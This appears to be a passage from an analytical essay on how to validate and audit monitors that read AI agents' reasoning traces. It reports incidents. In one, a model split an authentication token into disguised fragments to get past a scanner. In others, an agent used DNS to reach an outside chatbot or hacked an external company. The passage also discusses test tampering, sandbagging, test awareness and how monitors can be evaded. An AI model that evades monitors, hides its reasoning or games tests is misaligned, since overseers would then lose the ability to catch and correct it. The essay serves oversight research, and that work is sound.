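By October 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its layered system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. These methods offset some of one another's weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real but include only misconduct that someone noticed. Simulated attacks can cover misconduct that nobody has seen, though a monitor's miss rate depends heavily on which attacks the evaluators choose. An audit of ordinary traffic can find false alarms and, if it includes traces the monitor did not flag, some of the misses.

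Published incidents are more informative about how a monitor can succeed than about how often it does. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Without knowing how many such incidents occurred in total, we can't tell whether the six cases came from a monitor that catches nearly everything or one that catches very little.

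In one OpenAI case with reported times, an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an external chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. The detection was quick, but whether it was quick enough depends on how much harm an agent can do before someone stops it.

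OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller account of monitoring that failed and was then rebuilt. During limited internal use, a model designed to work for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, a scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. Its reasoning explicitly described this as a way to get round the scanner.

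A monitor that checks one action at a time underrepresents this kind of misconduct, because each step can look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged every miss low in severity.

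This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had learned from these failures when it built the new safeguards, so the replay partly tested them on familiar material. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily misbehave again in every replay. The severity of a miss also depends on how the monitored property is defined. One of the minor misses was a command that would have tried to end every process the model was allowed to end, but it timed out first. A monitor for reckless actions should flag that command, even though a monitor for actual harm can reasonably ignore it.

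OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It also reports seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This supports the claim about the safeguards only if OpenAI would have noticed a circumvention that the monitor missed.

### Models that suspect a test

Results from designed tests carry over to ordinary use only if models behave and write similarly in both, which has become harder to assume. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), on joint work with OpenAI, warned that models' growing ability to recognise alignment tests complicated its results. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered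 that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it, though in this case the suspicion was correct. The 96% would matter less if the model considered this possibility just as often in ordinary work, because its test traces would resemble its other traces in this respect. An evaluator therefore also needs the rate in real use.

If the rates differ, a monitor's results could be misleading. The model may misbehave less when it suspects a test, which would make misconduct look rarer than it is in real use. It may also misbehave differently, or write about it differently, so the true-positive rate from the test would not apply to real use. A monitor could also learn to treat "this may be a test" as a sign of misconduct, if the phrase is more common in the development traces that contain misconduct.

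An evaluator could measure the monitor separately on traces in which the model doesn't mention being tested, but there may be too few. If 96% of traces mention it, a set of 500 traces with misconduct would contain only about 20 that don't. If the monitor caught 18 of those, its true-positive rate on such traces could be roughly 70% to 97%. Some of the 20 may also come from runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't write it down. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would make such runs more common, for the same reason that Google's penalty hid reward hacking.

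OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats test awareness as a question of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Besides using fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and internal deployment, simulates deployment, and runs adversarial audits. Realistic simulations should reduce the problem, though a developer still has to check that the model cannot distinguish the simulations from real work.

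Evidence about monitors can also go out of date. The weakening that Taylor and colleagues found fits AISI's May 2026 warning that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. A better score on an old test set would not show that a monitor still works on newer models.

The trend does not run in the same direction for every property. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, as measured by a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody could have checked this property then. The implications for monitoring are also uncertain, since control over a chain of thought seems to be more than one ability.

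### The Hugging Face intrusion

One incident has prompted a dispute over whether reading the model's reasoning would have added anything. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system that had taken many thousands of actions across short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the system was one of its own. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation, without the classifiers it normally uses to stop high-risk cyber activity.

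A sceptic can argue that a reasoning monitor would have produced only imprecise and redundant signals here. The model's instructions were to find and exploit weaknesses, so even well-behaved runs would have produced traces full of plans to break into computers, and a monitor looking for such plans would have flagged almost every run. Signs that something had actually gone wrong, such as connections to an outside company, would have appeared in network records anyway. On this view, containment failed, and better network controls would have helped more than adding a monitor to read the traces.

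The reply is that this monitor targets hacking in general, when the property of interest was hacking something outside the evaluation. A trace in which a model attacks its assigned target differs from one in which it decides to attack a real company, and a monitor given the permitted targets might separate the two. It might also do so before the first outside connection, whereas a network record exists only afterward. OpenAI could also have used it to learn which model was responsible and what that model was trying to do, which Hugging Face could not work out from its side.

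Rein lends some support to both positions. Recent incidents in which AI systems hacked other companies left a great deal of evidence in reasoning traces, which suggests that a monitor would have had something useful to read. But the incidents also left evidence in logs and other records, so the traces may have repeated what was available elsewhere.

The disagreement is about what the trace adds to the other evidence, and when. A developer could test this by replaying such runs with two monitors, one that reads only the actions and network records and another that also reads the reasoning, with their thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate. If the second catches more cases, or catches them before the model leaves the permitted environment, the reasoning is worth monitoring. The reply's argument about what a monitor should look for is stronger, but whether a monitor would have acted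 in time has to be tested.

### Cases that nobody flagged

All these observations are limited because they mostly cover cases that someone or something noticed. Rein takes the evidence left by recent incidents as a sign that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour. That is plausible, but systems that hid it well would not have left any incidents to examine. Because a system might also tamper with the records, he argues that developers should treat the tools that record and display an agent's work as critical to security. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in coverage. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, for example, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report several new vulnerabilities they discovered in the system that OpenAI was using on 21 July 2026.

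Reading a random sample of the traces that the monitor passed is the direct way to look for misses, but rare misconduct makes it expensive. In the example with a million traces, 5 of the 989,906 unflagged ones contain misconduct. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. If the reviewers found nothing, they could be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 unflagged traces contained misconduct, which still allows for nearly 300 misses. With 95 cases caught, the true-positive rate could then be as low as

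$$\frac{95}{95 + 297} \approx 24\%$$

So an audit of 10,000 traces could come back clean whether the monitor detects 95% of misconduct or only a quarter of it. Even this assumes that the reviewers recognise every case they read, which they cannot do if the model did the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

Evidence from outside the traces can reveal some of the failures that monitors miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown failures from users' responses. A user who complains that a model deleted the wrong files supplies a label that does not depend on the monitor or on the model's account of its own reasoning. If the monitor passed that trace, the developer has found a miss. The method works best for failures that users notice and object to, and users won't complain about a deception they haven't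 noticed.

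## How to build and audit a validity argument for a monitor

None of the evidence described so far is enough by itself to validate a monitor, so a developer has to combine several kinds in a form that an outsider can check. AI researchers seldom do this even for benchmarks, which are simpler than monitors. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did.

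### What to report

Several recommendations by Bean and colleagues apply directly to monitors. A developer should define the property and say which parts of it the test leaves out. The test should not depend on unrelated skills. For example, a monitor that has to return its verdict in a strict format may fail because of the format. The developer should also hold out some cases for later testing and check whether the monitor's errors correlate with something other than the target property. Anyone who skips an item on the checklist should publish the reason.

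Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose five "cards" with 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The cards cover the judge's context, criteria, prototyping, final set-up and evaluation. Some of the questions would be revealing for a monitor, such as which models and prompts the developer tried, why the tuning stopped, what the criteria miss, and how the developer plans to maintain or retire the system. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that people often assume a judge that worked in earlier studies will work in a new setting.

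The cards record decisions but don't set a standard, so a developer could answer all 45 questions honestly about a monitor that misses half of all misconduct. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reduces 730 recommended practices from 52 studies to a five-part framework, but its review left out agent testing, the area closest to most monitoring.

### The nearest published example

Li and colleagues come closer to a validity argument. They want every claim about oversight to come with a "licensing statement", which lists the links between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict and marks each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. The evidence justifies a conclusion only if it supports every link the conclusion needs.

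In their example, a university wants to know when an AI tutor defers to false claims of authority. They mark the monitor's link as supported because GPT-5.4 sorted all 22 expert-hint cases correctly, so the university may use the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims. But nobody has shown that the trace reflects the model's computation, so the university may not tell students that the trace shows how the tutor reached its answer.

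The 22 correct verdicts are weaker support than they seem. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's accuracy would run from 84.6% to 100%, and the researchers instead chose these cases by their results in a separate experiment on the model's activations. The main text licenses the monitor for "cases like these", while the appendix licenses it only within the evaluated set. The appendix's narrower scope is right, but the university needs verdicts on answers that nobody has checked yet. Kane's chain has a separate link for the step from evaluated cases to unchecked ones, which the licensing statement lacks.

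*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks, with a last step in which the researcher narrows the inference to fit the evidence. One of its cases is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. When other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. The results therefore support claims about which model is better, but not about absolute error rates.

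*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) extends the testing *Standards* to generative AI that marks written answers. Nobody seems to have published a full Kane-style validity argument for a reasoning monitor, so the argument below applies his method to an invented case.

### A claim that can fail

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor flags test tampering by a coding agent well enough to gate the agent's changes. The agent submits changes to a company's software. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning trace, commands and altered code. A flagged change waits for an engineer, and every other change goes into the product automatically.

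Tampering here means getting a test to pass by altering it, skipping it or writing code that recognises it, instead of doing what the task requires. An edit doesn't count if the agent had a good reason for it and reported it to the user. Without this exception, the monitor would have to flag an agent that corrects an obvious typo in a test and reports it. The developer requires a miss rate of at most 1% and a false-positive rate of at most 3%.

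Tampering is a convenient property because it leaves evidence outside the trace. The developer can compare the test files before and after the agent's run, or keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them on the finished code. Many other properties lack such a check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but left out criterion validity, because no gold-standard measures exist for the constructs the paper covers. A developer who claimed to detect deception would have the same difficulty.

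| Inference | Assumption | Evidence needed | Strongest rebuttal | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The monitor reads the whole record and applies the written definition | Verdicts change when the definition changes | The monitor applies its own idea of cheating | Verdicts ignore a changed definition |
| Generalisation | The test cases are independent and new to the monitor | No misses in 300 tampering cases; few flags on 1,000 innocent ones | The cases are variations on a few tasks | A fresh set shows a miss rate clearly above 1% |
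| Extrapolation | Tampering in real work resembles the test cases | Hidden tests on changes that the monitor passed; attempts to evade it | The agent tampers without writing about it | Hidden tests expose more tampering than a 1% miss rate allows |
| Decision | Holding flagged changes and releasing the rest is better than the alternatives | Review times, the cost of a miss, and results for simpler rules | A simpler rule would do as well | A simpler rule misses no more and holds fewer honest changes |

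### Scoring

A monitor may detect cheating without applying the definition it was given. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave judges modified definitions of safety. Applying these definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the judges' predictions, but only 5% changed on average.

The developer can run the same kind of test here on 100 records of justified edits that the agent reported. The monitor should pass them under the original definition and flag them after the developer deletes the exception from the definition. If it flags 90 of them both times, it is not applying the exception, and its verdicts do not measure tampering as the developer defined it.

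A monitor may return no verdict on some records. When Li and colleagues tried a jury of models from different developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied usable votes for only 15 of 59 analyses by one model. The gate should hold any change without a verdict. Otherwise, an agent could get a change through by producing a record that the monitor can't process. If a held change was benign, the developer should count it as a false alarm.

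### Generalisation

If a monitor misses a share $p$ of tampering, the chance that it misses none of 300 independent cases is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If the monitor misses none of 300 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1% with 95% confidence. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so the developer would fail the requirement. If the monitor flags 20 of 1,000 innocent changes, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 2.9%, just within the limit.

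The 1% bound applies only to cases that the developer collects in the same way as those 300. If all 300 come from short Python tasks, the developer can't use the result to judge the monitor on a large Java project. The developer also can't count any case that was used to write the monitor's instruction.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 300 cases are ten runs on each of 30 tasks, and the monitor gives the same verdict on every run of a task. There are then effectively 30 cases, and the bound rises to about 10%. Reynolds had this problem in a pilot with 54 model outputs but only 18 test items. With the outputs grouped by item, the intervals for four of six kinds of label were too wide to distinguish the judge from one that always gave the same answer.

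### Extrapolation

Extrapolation is probably the weakest link. To collect 300 tampering cases, the developer has to provoke them or take them from recorded incidents, and both sources favour tampering that is easy to recognise. Suppose 90% of real tampering resembles the test cases and the monitor misses 1% of it. In the other 10%, the agent writes nothing about its plan and the monitor misses 60%. The overall miss rate is

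$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 6.9\%$$

The test on 300 cases could come back clean even though the monitor misses nearly seven times as much as the developer allows.

Hidden tests can help estimate the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 changes in three weeks. The monitor flags 56 that turn out to be tampering, and hidden tests expose 4 more among the changes it passed. The estimated miss rate is 4 in 60, or 6.7%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%. That is enough to reject the 1% requirement. The true rate may be higher, because the hidden tests will not expose every case. An engineer has to inspect each failure, since code can also fail a hidden test when there was no tampering.

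The developer should also test for tampering that has not happened yet. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) argues that evaluators should give the monitored model every aid that a prompt can provide, including a description of the monitor, strategies for hiding its reasoning, and automated searches for better strategies. A widely used model will probably encounter such strategies because researchers publish them. If any prompt lets the model evade the monitor, the developer should assume that the model can also evade it in deployment.

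The paired test described earlier would show whether the monitor responds to the tampering itself.

### Decision

Even an accurate monitor may be a poor gate if a simpler rule works as well, such as holding every change that edits a test file for review. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a week and tampers in 20 of them. A monitor with a 2% false-positive rate would hold about 20 honest changes. If a quarter of the honest changes edit a test file, the simple rule would hold 245. At ten minutes per change, the rule would require about 41 hours of unnecessary review a week, compared with about three for the monitor. The rule would also miss code that recognises a test without altering it.

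In a project where only 1% of honest changes touch the tests, the rule would hold about 10 honest changes. It might then be a better gate than the monitor, if nearly all tampering involves editing the tests. A developer who reports only the monitor's accuracy leaves out this comparison.

The gate can also fail if the agent may try again. If each attempt at tampering has an independent 1% chance of getting through, twenty attempts have a combined chance of

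$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The company could prevent this by stopping the whole task after the first confirmed case.

### When one link fails

The original claim fails on the invented results above, because a clean result on the 300 test cases cannot make up for the four misses in real work. Freiesleben and Zezulka repeat Kane's comparison of the inferences to the spans of a bridge, since one failed inference may be enough to defeat the conclusion.

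*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) also warns against averaging strong and weak evidence into one score. It proposes a "Validity Case" for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. The Validity Case specifies what should happen when the evidence falls short: narrowing the use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reviewing decisions already made.

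The company in this example could still use the monitor to decide which changes engineers read first. It should stop releasing unflagged changes automatically, or add hidden tests before release. It should also recheck the changes the gate has already let through.

### Where a validity argument fits in a safety case

A safety case has to show that a whole system is acceptably safe for a specific use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, railways and other industries followed after their own accidents.

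A validity argument establishes only what a monitor's verdicts mean and what a developer may do with them. A safety case also has to cover what else could go wrong, which other safeguards exist and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A valid monitor can be part of an unsafe system, for example if nobody responds to its flags at night.

Schulz sketches a safety case for an AI system that might copy itself out of the developer's control. The safety case makes two main claims, that the model can't do this without written reasoning and that a monitor will flag any written reasoning about it. Schulz includes the monitor's ability to flag such reasoning in the sketch but leaves the details to existing work on control. A validity argument would belong in that part of the safety case.

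The claim about written reasoning also supports the extrapolation link, because it rules out cases in which the model plans silently. It would not help with test tampering, because changing an expected value from 7 to 5 takes almost no reasoning. The monitor in the worked example therefore has to read the code changes as well as the trace.

Safety engineers have criticized how AI researchers build safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to one that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A developer would make the same mistake by writing "the monitor scored 95% on our test set" beneath "the monitor will catch attempts to escape".

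They also object that these safety cases focus on tests at deployment and give little attention to decisions made during development. For a monitor, addressing this objection would mean defining tampering before anyone writes the instruction, rather than choosing a definition afterwards to suit the results.

Several pieces of evidence may also fail together, since diverse evidence need not be independent, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes. Both claims in the sketch about copying depend on tests of what the model can do. If the model deliberately underperforms on these tests, it may seem unable to plan without writing and unable to disguise its reasoning, and both claims would be wrong. Schulz treats this as a possible critical weakness.

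### How an audit would work

A monitor's developers shouldn't hold the final test cases, because they can then keep adjusting the monitor until it passes. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. If the developers try twenty versions that are no better, and the versions' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. An auditor, or a separate team in the company, should keep a sealed test set, use it once on the final version, and then replace it.

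Before opening the sealed set, the developer and the auditor should agree in writing on:

- the claim, the definition of tampering and the use of the verdicts;
- how many cases there are and where they come from;
- the threshold for a flag and the error rates that count as a pass;
- the treatment of missing verdicts and disputed labels;
- the results that would defeat each link.

These commitments stop the developer from reclassifying an awkward miss as an excused edit afterwards. In the tests on impossible coding tasks, changing the definition of cheating moved one monitor's score by about 17 percentage points. Two people should label each case before they see the monitor's verdict, and the audit should report how often they disagreed.

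The auditor needs the monitor's exact instruction, the versions the developer rejected, the agent's full traces and the code changes. The auditor must also be able to run the monitor on new cases. Summaries of the traces aren't enough. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

This kind of access has some precedent. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made employees available for questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on sabotage risk. An exercise like this can reveal a monitor's vulnerabilities, but it doesn't estimate how much ordinary misconduct the monitor misses,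 so an audit also needs the sealed cases.

### When the evidence expires

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) uses the term "compliance fiction" for the assumption that a system that passed an assessment on one date still meets the standard later. Evidence about a monitor can become outdated even if the monitor stays the same, because the agent or its work may change. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* goes further and allows no transfer of evidence between deployments.

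Not every change requires a completely new argument. Reynolds separates changes to the model under test from changes to the judge's instruction and to the categories it uses, because each one invalidates different evidence. For the tampering monitor, the developer could agree on these rules in advance:

| Change | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| New monitor model, instruction or threshold | Test the monitor again on a fresh sealed set |
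| New version of the agent | Collect new tampering cases from that agent |
| Training that rewards the agent for avoiding flags | Suspend the claim until hidden tests show that tampering has fallen along with the flags |
| New programming language or type of project | Limit the claim to the old work until new cases are available |
| New definition of tampering | Relabel the cases and test the monitor again |
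| More tampering, or slower reviewers | Recalculate the decision |

Chehbouni and colleagues note that companies may update proprietary models without notice. A developer who rents the monitor's model from another company could run it every week on the same few hundred records. If the verdicts change more than they usually do between runs, the model has probably changed, and the developer should suspend the claim and test again.

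### Box-ticking, cost and secrecy

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that exists only to satisfy a procedure. Habli and colleagues cite a review that highlighted this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

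Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. A validity argument is further protected if the developer names in advance the results that would defeat it, because a bad result then changes what the monitor is allowed to do. This works only if somebody can enforce the change. If the same manager sets the requirement, reads the results and has promised a release date, the argument may well become a formality.

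There is also little evidence that structured arguments make systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this about safety cases, which industries have adopted largely because they seem sensible. Validity arguments for monitors have no track record. Researchers could start testing them by giving auditors the documents for monitors with known flaws, with and without a validity argument, and comparing how many flaws the auditors find in each case.

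A more practical objection is the amount of work involved. If two engineers each spend half an hour on every tampering case, labelling 300 cases takes 300 hours. The developer also has to label the innocent changes and collect new tampering cases whenever the agent changes. This much work seems reasonable for a gate that releases code without human review, but it would be excessive for a monitor that only suggests which traces to read first. For that monitor, it may be enough to find no misses in 30 cases, which bounds the miss rate at about 10%. The developer can also start with the link in the argument that is most likely to fail. In the worked example, three weeks of hidden tests would have defeated the claim before anyone labelled the 300 cases.

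Developers also have reasons to keep some information secret. An agent that has read a monitor's instruction may find the monitor easier to evade. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations in their model cards, as appropriate, once standard tests exist. But it declines to recommend publishing the chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push developers to train models to write more presentable reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

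A developer with good reason not to publish every trace can still show traces to an auditor who keeps them confidential. The developer could publish the claim, the definition, the dates and versions, the source of the cases and the number of errors, and show the instruction and the sealed set only to the auditor. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, so they should also know who paid for the audit and whether the developer could block publication of a bad result.
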